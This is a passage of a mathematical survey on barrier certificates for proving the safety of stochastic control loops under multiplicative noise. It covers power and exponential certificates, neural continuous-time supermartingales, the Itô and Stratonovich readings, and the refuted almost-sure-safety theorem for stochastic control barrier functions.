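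Because of the tail, long-run moments are finite only for powers below the critical exponent, as *The transition from homeostasis to stochasticity induced catastrophe* (2024) notes. The long-run variance is infinite with $\sigma = 0.5$. With $\sigma = 0.3$ it is finite, but the fourth moment is infinite.

An engineer may meet this model without an explicit random factor, as a measured noise variance with a constant part and a part proportional to $x^2$. Borkovec and Klüppelberg proved a power-law tail for such a loop, with an exponent that depends on the contraction, the proportional part of the variance and the noise distribution. Klüppelberg and Pergamenchtchikov (2004) showed in *The tail of the stationary distribution of a random coefficient AR(q) model* that, in the Gaussian case, the random-factor and state-dependent-variance descriptions give the same process in distribution.

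So the state eventually passes any limit. Rhee and colleagues prove that the mean time to leave a ball of radius $R$ grows like $R^{p^*}$, in the sense that the ratio of the logarithm of the mean time to $\log R$ tends to $p^*$. Doubling the safety limit therefore multiplies the mean time by about 9 with $\sigma = 0.3$ and by about 3 with $\sigma = 0.5$. Under additive Gaussian noise alone, the mean time grows exponentially in $R^2$.

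Power certificates reproduce this rate. For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$, $s = 0.1$, a limit of 10 and a start at zero, the certificate is $(|x|/10)^p$.

| Power $p$ | Smallest valid $\beta$ | Certified safety over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.082 | none |
| 1 | 0.0080 | 0.20 |
| 1.7 | 0.00036 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.060 | none |

For powers below $p^*$, the largest rise is at zero, where only the added noise acts, and $\beta$ is proportional to $(s/R)^p$. The bound therefore stays useful for a number of steps proportional to $R^p$. With $p$ just below $p^*$, this nearly matches the growth rate that Rhee and colleagues prove for the true exit time. The quadratic's power, 2, is just above $p^*$, and its $\beta$ is more than 160 times that of $|x|^{1.7}$.

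### Exponential certificates

Exponentials such as $\exp(\lambda x^2)$ suit additive Gaussian noise, because the tail of the noise falls off in the same way as the certificate rises. For $x' = ax + sw$ the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda x'^2} \mid x\bigr] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2\lambda s^2}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda a^2x^2}{1-2\lambda s^2}\right),$$

which is finite if $2\lambda s^2 < 1$ and infinite otherwise. The limit doesn't depend on $x$, so an engineer who chooses $\lambda$ small enough has dealt with it everywhere.

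For the multiplicative loop, the standard deviation is $\sigma|x|$ instead of $s$. The expected next value is finite only where $2\lambda\sigma^2x^2 < 1$, which is $|x| < 2.36$ for $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$. At any safe state beyond this distance, the expected next value is infinite, so no $\beta$ satisfies the expectation condition.

With the same numbers, the certificate fails well before that point, because its expected next value stays below its present value only for $|x|$ up to about 0.76. A smaller $\lambda$ increases this distance but flattens the function. Keeping $\beta = 0$ for all $|x| < R$ requires $\lambda R^2$ to be at most about 0.58. The certificate, scaled to equal 1 at the limit, is then at least $e^{-0.58} \approx 0.56$ everywhere, so it can certify a safety probability of at most 44 per cent even for a loop that starts at rest at zero, where the quadratic certifies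 100 per cent.

### Capping the certificate at 1

The average is infinite because $B$ takes enormous values at states that are already unsafe. The proof only needs $B \ge 1$ at those states, so one can replace $B$ by $\bar B(x) = \min(B(x), 1)$.

The capped function is a valid certificate whenever the original is. It is nonnegative, it is at most $\eta$ on the initial states, and it equals 1 on the unsafe states. For the expectation condition, $\bar B$ is never larger than $B$ and never larger than 1, so at every safe state

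$$\mathbb{E}[\bar B(x') \mid x] \;\le\; \min\bigl(\mathbb{E}[B(x') \mid x],\,1\bigr) \;\le\; \min\bigl(B(x)+\beta,\,1\bigr) \;\le\; \bar B(x) + \beta.$$

When $\beta = 0$, this means capping preserves the supermartingale property. The old $\beta$ remains valid after capping, and a smaller one may be enough. For the quartic with $\sigma = 0.3$, capping lowers $\beta$ from 0.118 to about 0.015, and the bound remains useful for about 65 steps instead of 8.

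Capping a certificate function makes every average finite, but it doesn't correct a bad shape. With the safety limit at 3 and $\exp(x^2 - 9)$ capped at 1, the smallest valid $\beta$ is about 0.17, so the bound on the failure probability reaches 1 within six steps. The exponential is so steep that its value at 2.55 is only 0.08, although a state there has an 18 per cent chance of crossing the limit in the next step.

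Capping the certificate first and then lowering it inside the safe set gives the largest gain. Chen and colleagues test their conditions on the loop $x' = (-0.5 + w)x$, with $w$ uniform between $-1$ and 1. The safe set is $|x| \le 1$, the initial state is $-0.9$ and the horizon is 50 steps. The exact failure probability is 0.2321. Their best polynomial of degree 6 gives an upper bound of 0.5891, only slightly below the 0.5903 from the older conditions. The certificate $|x|^{5.2}$, whose exponent is just below this loop's critical exponent, gives 0.578.

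Now let $B$ be $0.32x^2$ on the safe set and jump to 1 outside it. A continuous certificate has to reach 1 at the edge of the safe set, but this one reaches only 0.32 there. The expectation condition still holds with $\beta = 0$. It is tightest near $|x| = 0.895$, where the coefficient has to be at least 0.3199. At the start, $B = 0.32 \times 0.81 = 0.259$, which bounds the failure probability for all time and is close to the exact failure probability over 50 steps.

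Capping a certificate function makes it nonconvex, so an engineer can no longer replace the true noise with larger noise that has a fixed distribution. The moment method also fails because the average of a capped polynomial isn't a combination of the noise's moments. For a single Gaussian variable, this average has a formula that uses the normal distribution function. In general, the verifier has to use noise cells or transition probabilities between regions, both of which handle the jump easily.

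### Conditions over several steps

Some certificates rise in one step but fall over several. A $k$-inductive certificate makes use of this. Its average may rise by up to $c$ in any single step, but it must not rise over $k$ steps taken together. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, recall the resulting bound, which holds for all time:

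$$\Pr[\text{safe}] \ge 1 - k\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}k(k-1)\,c.$$

This relaxation does not help for powers in the one-dimensional loop, because the growth factor over $k$ steps is exactly $h(p)^k$. For example, a quartic that grows by a factor of 1.118 in one step grows by 1.25 in two.

With more than one state variable, checking the decrease over several steps can help. Let $x_1' = 2mx_2$ and $x_2' = 0.4mx_1$, where $m = 1 + 0.3w$. The squared distance from zero can grow 4.36-fold on average in one step, but over two steps its average always falls to 0.76 times its starting value. Rhee and colleagues define $h(p)$ for several variables as the long-run growth rate of the $p$th power of a product of random matrices. If $h(p) < 1$, then $|x|^p$ meets the $k$-step condition for some $k$, so there is no need to search for a function with a better shape.

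The allowance $c$ weakens the bound under multiplicative noise, because it has to cover the rise at every safe state and the rise is largest next to the limit. In the two-variable loop, $c$ is 3.36 and the bound is negative. Oumer and colleagues propose a version that drops $c$ and bounds the average after one, two and up to $k-1$ steps only for paths that begin in the initial set. If the loop starts within a tenth of the limit, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.0436, and the certified probability is 0.946 for all time. An ordinary certificate with the right weights, $x_1^2 + 5x_2^2$, gives 0.950, so the new version makes a certificate easier to find but doesn't improve the bound.

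Their experiments all use additive noise. For both a two-dimensional predator–prey model and a four-dimensional system, the search found neither a standard certificate up to degree 8 nor a plain $k$-inductive one with $k \le 3$. A sequence of several polynomials, each bounding the expected next value of its successor, certified probabilities of 0.856 and 0.9997, respectively. The last function in the sequence must still be a supermartingale, so under multiplicative noise the critical exponent limits it as before.

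Oumer and colleagues freeze the process just before it would leave the region under study, so an escape doesn't count as a failure. Strong multiplicative noise makes such escapes more common. If leaving the region is dangerous, the engineer has to include everything outside it in the unsafe set.

### Five conditions compared

The choice of inequalities also matters. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods* compares five sets of conditions for reaching a target safely without a deadline. They differ in what they assume about the loop:

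- One set combines a supermartingale for safety with a second function that falls by a fixed amount per step outside the target. It needs a positive probability of staying safe forever.
- The additive and multiplicative reach-avoid supermartingales of Žikelić and colleagues use a single function. In their original form they need an invariant region, which no noise value can make the state leave.
- Another set works with a lower bound $h$ on the probability of success, at most 0 on unsafe states and at most 1 on the target, and requires $h(x) \le \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[h(x')]$ with a constant $\lambda < 1$.
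- The last set uses $\lambda = 1$ and adds a second function, which must be bounded.

For the loop $x' = (a+\sigma w)x$ with Gaussian $w$, the only invariant regions are the point zero and the entire line. This suggests using the usual fix of counting every state outside the region as unsafe.

Only one of the four test systems has multiplicative noise. It is a two-population model with

$$x' = 0.5x - xy, \qquad y' = (-0.5+\theta)\,y + xy,$$

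where $\theta$ is uniform between $-1$ and 1. The state must come within 0.1 of zero without leaving a disc of radius 2. The comparison left out the two reach-avoid supermartingales, since an invariant region may not exist. With polynomials of degree 8 and a required probability of 0.60, only the first set failed. At degree 10 all three remaining sets certified 0.85, and at degree 12 they certified 0.90, each in about six seconds or less. When $x = 0$, the average of $y^{12}$ grows about 7.5-fold per step, yet the higher degree did no harm. On a bounded safe set, the program can balance the high powers against the others.

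The paper's table gives $\lambda = 0.0009$ for the condition with that constant. This must be a misprint, because iterating the inequality shows that $h$ can't exceed $\lambda$ at an initial state outside the target. The value from the first test, 0.9999, would fit.

Neural certificates failed on this system under every condition tried. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of four or eight units, and the search stopped after ten rounds. The same search also failed on one of the three systems with additive noise, so the failure can't be attributed to the multiplicative term.

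The polynomial certificates that work depend on the noise being bounded. Because $\theta$ stays between $-1$ and 1, every state the loop can reach from the disc in one step lies in a 10 by 14 box, and the conditions only have to hold there. With Gaussian noise there is no such box, so the second function in the last set would have to be bounded on the whole plane, and the only polynomials bounded there are constants.

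## Discrete-time and continuous-time certificates under multiplicative noise

The infinite averages in the previous section came from single steps that land far outside the safe set. In continuous time a path has no jumps, so it can become unsafe only by crossing the edge of the safe set, and the certificate matters only up to that edge. A formula that uses derivatives of the certificate at a single point replaces the average over next states.

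### The generator

A continuous-time loop follows the stochastic differential equation

$$dX = f(X,\pi(X))\,dt + G(X,\pi(X))\,dW,$$

with drift $f$, diffusion matrix $G$ and a vector $W$ of independent Wiener processes. Over a short time $\Delta t$ the state moves by about $f\,\Delta t + G\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables. Expand a smooth function $V$ around $x$ to second order. The term linear in $\zeta$ averages to zero. The quadratic term does not, and it is of size $\Delta t$, the same order as the drift term. Dividing the average change by $\Delta t$ gives the generator

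$$\mathcal{L}V = \nabla V^{\mathsf T} f + \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}\bigl(GG^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla^2 V\bigr),$$

where $\nabla^2 V$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. For $V = x^{\mathsf T}Px$ the noise term is $\operatorname{tr}(G^{\mathsf T}PG)$, the trace from the discrete-time calculation. If $\mathcal{L}B \le \beta$ at every safe state, with $\beta$ now an allowance per unit of time, the probability of becoming unsafe within time $T$ is at most $\eta + \beta T$.

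For the multiplicative loop $dX = aX\,dt + \sigma X\,dW$, powers of the distance from zero again reproduce themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}|x|^p = p\,\bigl(a + \tfrac12\sigma^2(p-1)\bigr)\,|x|^p .$$

The bracket is zero at the critical exponent $p^* = 1 - 2a/\sigma^2$.

In continuous time, exponential certificates no longer have infinite expectations, but they still grow too fast to be supermartingales far from the origin. For $dx = ax\,dt + \sigma x\,dW$ with $a=-0.1$ and $\sigma=0.3$, the continuous counterpart of $x'=(0.9+0.3w)x$, the function $\exp(\lambda x^2)$ is a supermartingale on $|x| \le R$ only if $\lambda R^2 \le 0.61$, compared with 0.58 in discrete time.

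### Neural certificates in continuous time

Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, train such functions as neural networks for a controller that is already fixed. The state must reach a target without entering the unsafe set, and then stay in the target forever. Their certificate is a nonnegative, twice differentiable function $V$ with four levels $\alpha_S < \beta_S < \alpha_{RA} < \beta_{RA}$:

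1. $V \le \alpha_{RA}$ on the initial states and $V \ge \beta_{RA}$ on the unsafe ones;
2. $\mathcal{L}V$ stays below a negative constant outside the target, wherever $V \le \beta_{RA}$;
3. the states with $V \le \beta_S$ lie inside the target;
4. $\mathcal{L}V$ also stays below a negative constant inside the target, wherever $V \ge \alpha_S$.

The constants and sets may vary with time. According to their theorem, the state reaches the target safely with probability at least $1-\alpha_{RA}/\beta_{RA}$ and then stays there with probability at least $1-\alpha_S/\beta_S$. The argument for reaching the target is the same as for discrete-time reach-avoid supermartingales, with the generator in place of the one-step average.

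Because the conditions contain second derivatives, the network can't use rectified linear units, whose curvature is zero except at the kinks. Neustroev and colleagues use hyperbolic tangents, with a smooth nonnegative function at the output. When both required probabilities are 0.9, they aim for $\alpha_{RA}=1$, $\beta_{RA}=40$, $\beta_S=0.9$ and $\alpha_S=0.0225$. These levels would prove that both probabilities are at least 0.975, which leaves the verifier some slack. Training minimises violations of the conditions at 256 random states per step, plus a penalty on large weights, because large weights would loosen the later bounds.

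Every 1,000 steps, a verifier runs. It divides the state space into boxes (40,000 in one test and 160,000 in the other) and uses bound propagation to bound $V$ above and below on each box. From these bounds it computes the probabilities that the levels of $V$ can certify. If they suffice, it computes an upper bound on $\mathcal{L}V$ for each box. Where that bound isn't negative, it halves the box along each dimension and recomputes the bound. It often has to split boxes this way because bounds on $\mathcal{L}V$ are much looser than bounds on $V$.

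As printed, the rule for choosing boxes leaves some states unchecked. The verifier checks $\mathcal{L}V$ only on boxes where $V$ lies entirely between $\alpha_S$ and $\beta_{RA}$, so it skips boxes that straddle either level, although part of each one needs the check. Checking every box that touches this range would fix the problem.

The tests use two systems, each with one kind of noise. The first is an inverted pendulum with a neural network controller, where a Wiener process of constant strength disturbs the angular velocity. The second is a two-state geometric Brownian motion with a linear controller, where the noise is proportional to the state, with a coefficient of 0.2 for each variable. The method certified both systems over five random seeds.

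| System | Noise | Mean time per verification | Mean number of verifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Constant | 14.9 s | 3.2 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 0.2 times the state | 21.1 s | 11.2 |

The times don't show how much computation multiplicative noise adds, because the systems, the grids and the sets all differ. The multiplicative noise in this test is also too weak to cause the growth that ruled out high powers under strong noise. Even the 76th power of the distance from zero doesn't rise on average once the sign of the control term is corrected. The printed sign must be a misprint, because it makes the control term push the state outwards, contrary to the description in the text.

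### When one gust moves two states

Neustroev and colleagues write the generator with the second derivatives $\partial^2 V/\partial x_i^2$ but no mixed ones, and their appendix uses only the diagonal of the Hessian. This is correct when a separate Wiener process drives each state variable, because $GG^{\mathsf T}$ is then diagonal. Both test systems meet this condition, since the pendulum has noise in one variable and the other system has independent noise in its two variables.

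It fails when one gust disturbs two variables. Take

$$V = x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla^2V = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four entries of $GG^{\mathsf T}$ are 1, so the noise term is half the sum of the Hessian's entries, which is 3. Using only the diagonal entries gives 2. With drift $-x$, the true generator is $3-2V$ and the printed one is $2-2V$. For $V$ between 1 and 1.5, a verifier that uses only the diagonal would therefore wrongly conclude that $V$ decreases on average.

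Using only the diagonal can also overestimate the term. For $V = x_1^2 - x_1x_2 + x_2^2$, the true term is 1 and the diagonal still gives 2, which makes the certificate more conservative but not unsafe. The gap grows with the number of variables. If one gust moves $n$ of them equally and $V$ is the square of their sum, the true term is $n^2$ and the diagonal gives $n$. For an aircraft whose speed and pitch respond to the same gust, the calculation must include the mixed derivatives.

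The full noise term should take little extra computation. If $g_r$ is the column of $G$ for the $r$-th Wiener process, the term equals $\tfrac12\sum_r g_r^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla^2V\,g_r$, which needs only one second derivative of $V$ along each $g_r$. The formula that Neustroev and colleagues use for the Hessian of a network gives these values directly.

### Staying in the target forever

Neustroev and colleagues also assume that the system has an equilibrium at zero where the noise vanishes. Their pendulum violates this assumption because its noise has the same strength everywhere. The result for the pendulum is false, even though the proof never uses the assumption and one would normally be able to drop it.

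The problem is in the guarantee of staying, whose proof applies the supermartingale inequality to $V$ from the moment $V$ falls to $\alpha_S$. The conditions do not restrict $\mathcal{L}V$ where $V$ is below $\alpha_S$, so $V$ may rise there on average, in which case it is not a supermartingale.

A system with one state shows the consequence. Let

$$dX = -X\,dt + 0.5\,dW, \qquad V = x^2,$$

with the target $|x|\le 1$. Then $\mathcal{L}V = 0.25 - 2x^2$, which is at most $-0.25$ wherever $V \ge 0.25$. With $\alpha_S = 0.25$ and $\beta_S = 1$, the theorem promises that the state stays in the target forever with probability at least 0.75. In fact it leaves with certainty, after about 27 time units on average if it starts at zero. The same goes for the pendulum, whose noise never fades: its probability of staying forever is zero, not 0.9.

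Requiring the noise to vanish at zero isn't enough to make the theorem true. If the example is changed very close to zero so that the noise fades out there and the drift points outwards, all the conditions still hold and the state still leaves eventually. The proof needs $\mathcal{L}V \le 0$ on the whole region $V \le \beta_S$, a condition that Kushner's result rules out for noise that never vanishes. Such noise still allows a guarantee for a limited time. If $\mathcal{L}V \le c$ inside the target, the state leaves within time $T$ with probability at most $(\alpha_S + cT)/\beta_S$, which is 0.5 for one time unit in the example. The guarantee of reaching the target isn't affected, because its proof stops the process on arrival.

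### More noise and less risk

The appendix by Neustroev and colleagues contains a system that shows how far multiplicative noise departs from additive noise. Simplified to a fixed limit, it is

$$dX = 0.4\,X\,dt + \sigma X\,dW, \qquad X_0 = 1,$$

and reaching 10 counts as unsafe. Without noise, the state grows exponentially and reaches the limit after about 5.8 time units. With noise, the solution is $X_t = \exp\bigl((0.4-\tfrac12\sigma^2)t + \sigma W_t\bigr)$, so typical paths shrink once $\sigma$ exceeds $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$.

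The critical exponent $p^* = 1-0.8/\sigma^2$ gives the exact probability of reaching the limit of 10. The generator of $x^{p^*}$ is zero, so the average of $X^{p^*}$ stays at its initial value of 1 until the state reaches the limit. If $p^*$ is positive, every path either reaches 10 or shrinks towards zero, where $X^{p^*}$ adds nothing to the average. Therefore $1 = \Pr[\text{reach }10]\cdot 10^{p^*}$.

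| Noise $\sigma$ | Critical exponent | Probability of ever reaching 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | negative | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0.055 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.631 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.158 |

More noise lowers the risk here, although the average of $X$ grows like $e^{0.4t}$ for every $\sigma$. The risk stays above 0.1, which it approaches as $\sigma$ grows. Taking $\sigma=2$ as the worst-case law for a loop with $\sigma=1$ would certify a safety probability of 0.842 when the true one is 0.369. The Jensen argument for worst-case laws does not apply, because it needs a convex certificate and $x^{0.8}$ is concave. No convex power works as a certificate in this system, since $\mathcal{L}x^p$ is positive for every $p \ge 1$.

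### Itô's reading and Stratonovich's

These numbers depend on the convention used to define the noise term $\sigma X\,dW$. The term stands for a sum of many small products, each the noise strength $\sigma X$ times an increment of $W$, and $X$ changes during the increment. Itô's definition uses the strength at the start of each increment, while Stratonovich's uses the average of the strengths at the start and end.

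The difference doesn't disappear as the increments shrink. During a positive increment the noise raises $X$, which raises the noise strength, and during a negative one it lowers both. The averaged strength is therefore about $\sigma X + \tfrac12\sigma^2X\,\Delta W$. Multiplying it by $\Delta W$ gives a term $\tfrac12\sigma^2X\,(\Delta W)^2$, whose mean is $\tfrac12\sigma^2X\,\Delta t$. So the Stratonovich equation is equivalent to the Itô equation with an additional drift of $\tfrac12\sigma^2X$. For general noise the additional drift is $\tfrac12\sum_r (\partial g_r/\partial x)\,g_r$, where $\partial g_r/\partial x$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $g_r$.

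Under the Stratonovich interpretation, the solution of the example is $\exp(0.4t+\sigma W_t)$. Typical paths grow at rate 0.4 for every $\sigma$, so the state reaches 10 with probability 1. With $\sigma = 1$, the same equation gives a risk of 0.631 under Itô and 1 under Stratonovich.

The choice between Itô's and Stratonovich's equations depends on where the noise comes from. Gusts vary continuously, and the effect of a multiplicative gust depends on the aircraft's speed at that moment. Ordinary calculus applies to each such path, and as the gusts become shorter-lived, the motion approaches Stratonovich's equation, as Eugene Wong and Moshe Zakai proved in 1965 for a single state variable. Itô's equation fits noise that arrives as separate, independent shocks whose size depends on the state just before each shock. It also fits noise whose strength responds to the state more slowly than the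 noise changes, for instance because a digital controller holds its output between samples. The discrete loops of the earlier sections, where $G(x,\pi(x))$ multiplies a fresh $w$, lead to Itô's equation as the step shrinks.

If $G$ is constant, its derivatives are zero and the Itô and Stratonovich readings agree, so engineers who work only with additive noise can ignore the difference. For the aircraft near 20 m/s, the extra drift is about 0.03 m/s². Under the controller, this causes an average speed error of about 0.15 m/s, which is negligible because the limits are 8 m/s away. In general, an engineer with a Stratonovich model has to add the extra drift to $f$ before using the generator above, which assumes Itô's reading.

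### What a time step changes

A simulation or a discrete-time verifier often replaces the differential equation with the Euler step $x' = x + f\,\Delta t + G\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\zeta$. Neustroev and colleagues warn that the two systems differ even under additive noise. With a step of 1, the equation $dX = -\tfrac12X\,dt + dW$ becomes $x' = \tfrac12x + \zeta$. The mean is then multiplied by 0.5 per time unit instead of 0.61, and the long-run variance is 4/3 instead of 1.

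Under multiplicative noise, the time step can change whether the system is safe. For the example with $\sigma = 1$, Euler's method gives $x' = x\,(1+0.4\Delta t+\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\zeta)$. The table lists the average change of $\log|x|$ per time unit and the probability that $|x|$ ever reaches 10. For steps of 0.1 and 0.01, the listed probability is the upper bound proved with a power certificate for the Euler loop.

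| Step | Average change of $\log\lvert x\rvert$ | Probability of reaching 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.09 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.17 | at most 0.54 |
| 0.01 | −0.104 | at most 0.62 |
| Continuous time | −0.100 | 0.631 |

With a step of 0.1, the certificate is valid for the Euler loop, but its bound on the risk is too low for the differential equation. Part of the difference arises because some paths cross the limit and return between steps. Even with the exact solution, checking the state every 0.1 time units would detect a crossing in only about 61 per cent of runs.

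Quadratic certificates avoid the problem. For $B = x^{\mathsf T}Px$ with $B \ge 0$, the average change over one Euler step is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}[B(x')\mid x] - B(x) = \Delta t\,\mathcal{L}B(x) + \Delta t^2 f^{\mathsf T}Pf .$$

The last term is never negative. If the left side is at most $\beta$ at every safe state, then $\mathcal{L}B \le \beta/\Delta t$, and the continuous-time bound over $N$ steps is also $\eta + \beta N$. This bound covers the moments between steps too. The 79.8 per cent proved with the quadratic for the aircraft over ten seconds therefore also holds for the Itô differential equation whose Euler discretisation is the aircraft model, with a controller that reacts continuously. The 95.1 per cent from the sixth-degree polynomial doesn't carry over automatically, because the expansion of a higher power has further terms that can be negative.

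### When a certificate must exist

When a search for a certificate fails, the system may be unsafe or the method may be too weak. Bai Xue proves in two papers that a polynomial certificate exists whenever the system meets its requirement with a margin, which partly resolves this ambiguity.

*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) bounds the probability of leaving the safe set by a deadline $T$. The certificate $v(x,t)$ depends on the state and the time $t$ remaining. If $\partial v/\partial t \ge \mathcal{L}v$ on the safe set, $v \ge 1$ on its boundary, $v \ge 0$ at $t = 0$, and $v \le \epsilon$ on the initial states at $t = T$, then this probability is at most $\epsilon$.

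For the converse, suppose that the true probability is below $\epsilon$ from every initial state. This probability, as a function of $x$ and $t$, satisfies the conditions with equality, but it isn't smooth at $t=0$, where it jumps from 0 inside the safe set to 1 on the boundary. Xue therefore shifts the function slightly in time and adds a small growing term, which turns every equality into a strict inequality. A polynomial close enough to this function in value and in the relevant derivatives then satisfies the inequalities too. If the dynamics are polynomial and the sets are described by polynomial inequalities, a sum-of-squares program will find a certificate at some degree, but that degree isn't known in advance.

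A tight bound can require a high degree. For Brownian motion on the interval from $-1$ to 1, starting within 0.1 of zero, the exact probability of leaving within one time unit is at most 0.634. The program's certified bound was 0.8 at degree 4, 0.7 at degree 8 and 0.66 only at degree 16. Both of Xue's examples in this paper have additive noise.

The proof assumes that the diffusion is uniformly elliptic, meaning that the noise has at least some fixed strength in every direction at every safe state. Multiplicative noise that vanishes at a safe state violates this assumption. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) studies whether the state reaches a target safely, with no deadline. Its theorem needs ellipticity only between the target and the edge of the safe set, so it still applies if the noise vanishes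 inside the target.

Its first example, $dX = -X\,dt + \tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}X\,dW$, uses this freedom. An earlier section certified this equation by hand up to $|x|=10$. Here the state starts between 0.7 and 0.9 and has to come within 0.1 of zero before $|x|$ reaches 1. The critical exponent is 5, and the exact probability of success from the worst start, 0.9, is $(1-0.9^5)/(1-0.1^5) = 0.4095$.

Up to a rescaling, Xue's condition requires $\mathcal{L}v \ge \alpha v$ between the target and the edge of the safe set, with $v \le 1$ on the edge of the target, $v \le 0$ on the edge of the safe set and $v \ge \epsilon$ on the initial states. The constant $\alpha > 0$ gives less weight to late arrivals at the target, which makes the bound less precise. For this system one can compute by hand the best bound that each $\alpha$ allows and compare it with the largest of the four thresholds (0.3, 0.35, 0.4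 and 0.408) that the program certified at any degree up to 14.

| $\alpha$ | Best possible bound | Largest certified threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.353 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.403 | 0.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.409 | 0.408 |

With $\alpha=0.001$, degree 8 was enough for 0.408. Most of the failures at larger values of $\alpha$ come from the discount, which raising the degree can't remove. For $\alpha=0.1$ and a threshold of 0.3, the program succeeded at degree 8 but failed at degree 10, which again suggests numerical error in the solver.

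The existence results allow any drift without jumps or infinitely steep parts, which includes the usual neural networks, but the sum-of-squares search needs polynomial dynamics. The ellipticity condition excludes more systems. It fails for the pendulum of Neustroev and colleagues, where noise acts on the angular velocity and not directly on the angle. It also fails for their other test system, where the noise in one variable vanishes wherever that variable is zero, including at states far from the target, and for an aircraft model with more state variables than independent gusts. It holds for the aircraft model with speed as its only state, because the noise is positive at every speed between 12 and 28 m/s.

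Ellipticity is sufficient but not always necessary. Under geometric Brownian motion, the probability of reaching a limit before a deadline falls faster than any power of $|x|$ as the starting point $x$ approaches zero. This probability is therefore smooth at zero, and the construction in Xue's safety paper works for this system without ellipticity.

Without a deadline or a target, however, the converse can fail. In the example with drift 0.4 and $\sigma = 1$, a state starting at 1 stays below 10 forever with probability 0.369. Suppose that $V$ is differentiable at zero and satisfies $\mathcal{L}V \le 0$ on the whole safe set $|x|<10$. For $x>0$, this condition means that $V$ is concave in $s = x^{0.2}$. Near zero, $V$ changes at most in proportion to $x = s^5$, so its slope in $s$ starts at zero, and concavity keeps $V$ from rising after that. $V$ is therefore no larger at the boundary $x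 = 10$ than at the start $x = 1$, and it gives a lower bound of zero on the safety probability. The certificate $(x/10)^{0.2}$ gives the exact probability, 0.369, but its slope at zero is infinite, so neither a polynomial nor a smooth neural network can represent it.

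## Whether safety can be certified with probability one

In the last example, the state stayed below its limit forever with probability 0.369, so no certificate could have proved a higher probability. Control engineers often want a controller that never lets the state leave the safe set, and they usually build one from a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Without noise, the control input must keep $dh/dt \ge -h$ at every moment. The closer the state is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, so $h$ falls no faster than $e^{-t}$ and never reaches zero. A small optimisation at each moment can replace the output of any controller, including a neural network, with the nearest input that meets this condition.

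For several years, control theorists disagreed about whether a condition of this kind still gives certainty under noise.

### A theorem and its counterexample

Clark (2021), in *Control barrier functions for stochastic systems*, extended the idea to stochastic differential equations with two kinds of function. For a zero control barrier function, the generator takes the place of the derivative:

$$\mathcal{L}h \ge -h \quad \text{wherever } h > 0.$$

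A reciprocal control barrier function $B$ grows to infinity at the boundary of the safe set, as $1/h$ does, and must satisfy $\mathcal{L}B \le \alpha(h)$ for some increasing function $\alpha$ with $\alpha(0)=0$. Clark claims that a zero control barrier function (Theorem 3) or a reciprocal one (Theorem 2) keeps the state safe forever with probability one, but omits the proof of Theorem 2 for lack of space.

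Theorem 3 looks doubtful when $h$ is linear. The Hessian of $h$ is then zero and the noise drops out of the condition, so the same input would have to guarantee safety against noise of any strength.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem that these functions guarantee safety with probability one, using a simple example. Take $dx = dW$ with no control, and let $h(x) = x$, so that the safe states are the nonnegative ones. Then $\mathcal{L}h = 0$, so the condition $\mathcal{L}h \geq -h$ holds at every safe state. But the state is a Brownian motion, and if it starts at 1, it reaches zero within one time unit with probability 0.32, within 100 time units with probability 0.92, and eventually with certainty. The condition restricts the average of $h$, which never falls in this example, but not single paths.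 Over a short time, the noise moves $h$ much further than the drift does.

Clark's proof uses a comparison process $U$ that starts at a small threshold $\theta$. While $h$ is above $\theta$, $U$ is constant. While $h$ is below $\theta$, $U$ has the same noise as $h$ and a drift of $-\theta$. By induction over the times at which $h$ crosses $\theta$ downwards and upwards, the proof concludes that $U$ never exceeds $h$ or $\theta$. Since $U$ falls by at most $\theta$ per time unit on average, the probability that $h$ drops below $-\varepsilon$ before time $t$ would be at most $\theta t/\varepsilon$, and $\theta$ can be arbitrarily small.

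The induction covers all times only if the crossing times go to infinity, and for Brownian motion they do not. When the path first touches $\theta$, it is equally likely to be above or below $\theta$ any short time later, so it crosses immediately with probability at least one half. By a zero-one law, this probability is either 0 or 1, which means it must be 1. The same argument applies to every later crossing, so all the crossing times coincide and the induction covers no time after that instant.

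Tanaka's formula, which So and colleagues use later in the letter, gives the missing quantity, the local time of $h$ at $\theta$. Local time measures how much the path has gone back and forth across $\theta$. If $U$ collects all the movements of $h$ below $\theta$, then each time $h$ returns to $\theta$, $U$ has risen by half the local time. Local time starts to grow when $h$ first touches $\theta$, so $U \le \theta$ fails immediately afterward.

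In *Author's Reply to 'Comment(s) on "Control barrier functions for stochastic systems"'* (2025), Clark agrees that Theorem 3 is incorrect and supplies a corrected proof of Theorem 2. The error also affects Theorems 4 and 5 of the 2021 paper, whose proofs rely on Theorem 3. Theorem 5 concerns linear systems with a limit on one linear combination of the states. The counterexample, written as $dx = u\,dt + dW$ with $u = 0$, meets its conditions, so Theorem 5 is also false as stated. So and colleagues list five later papers that relied on the guarantee.

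### The term that was missing

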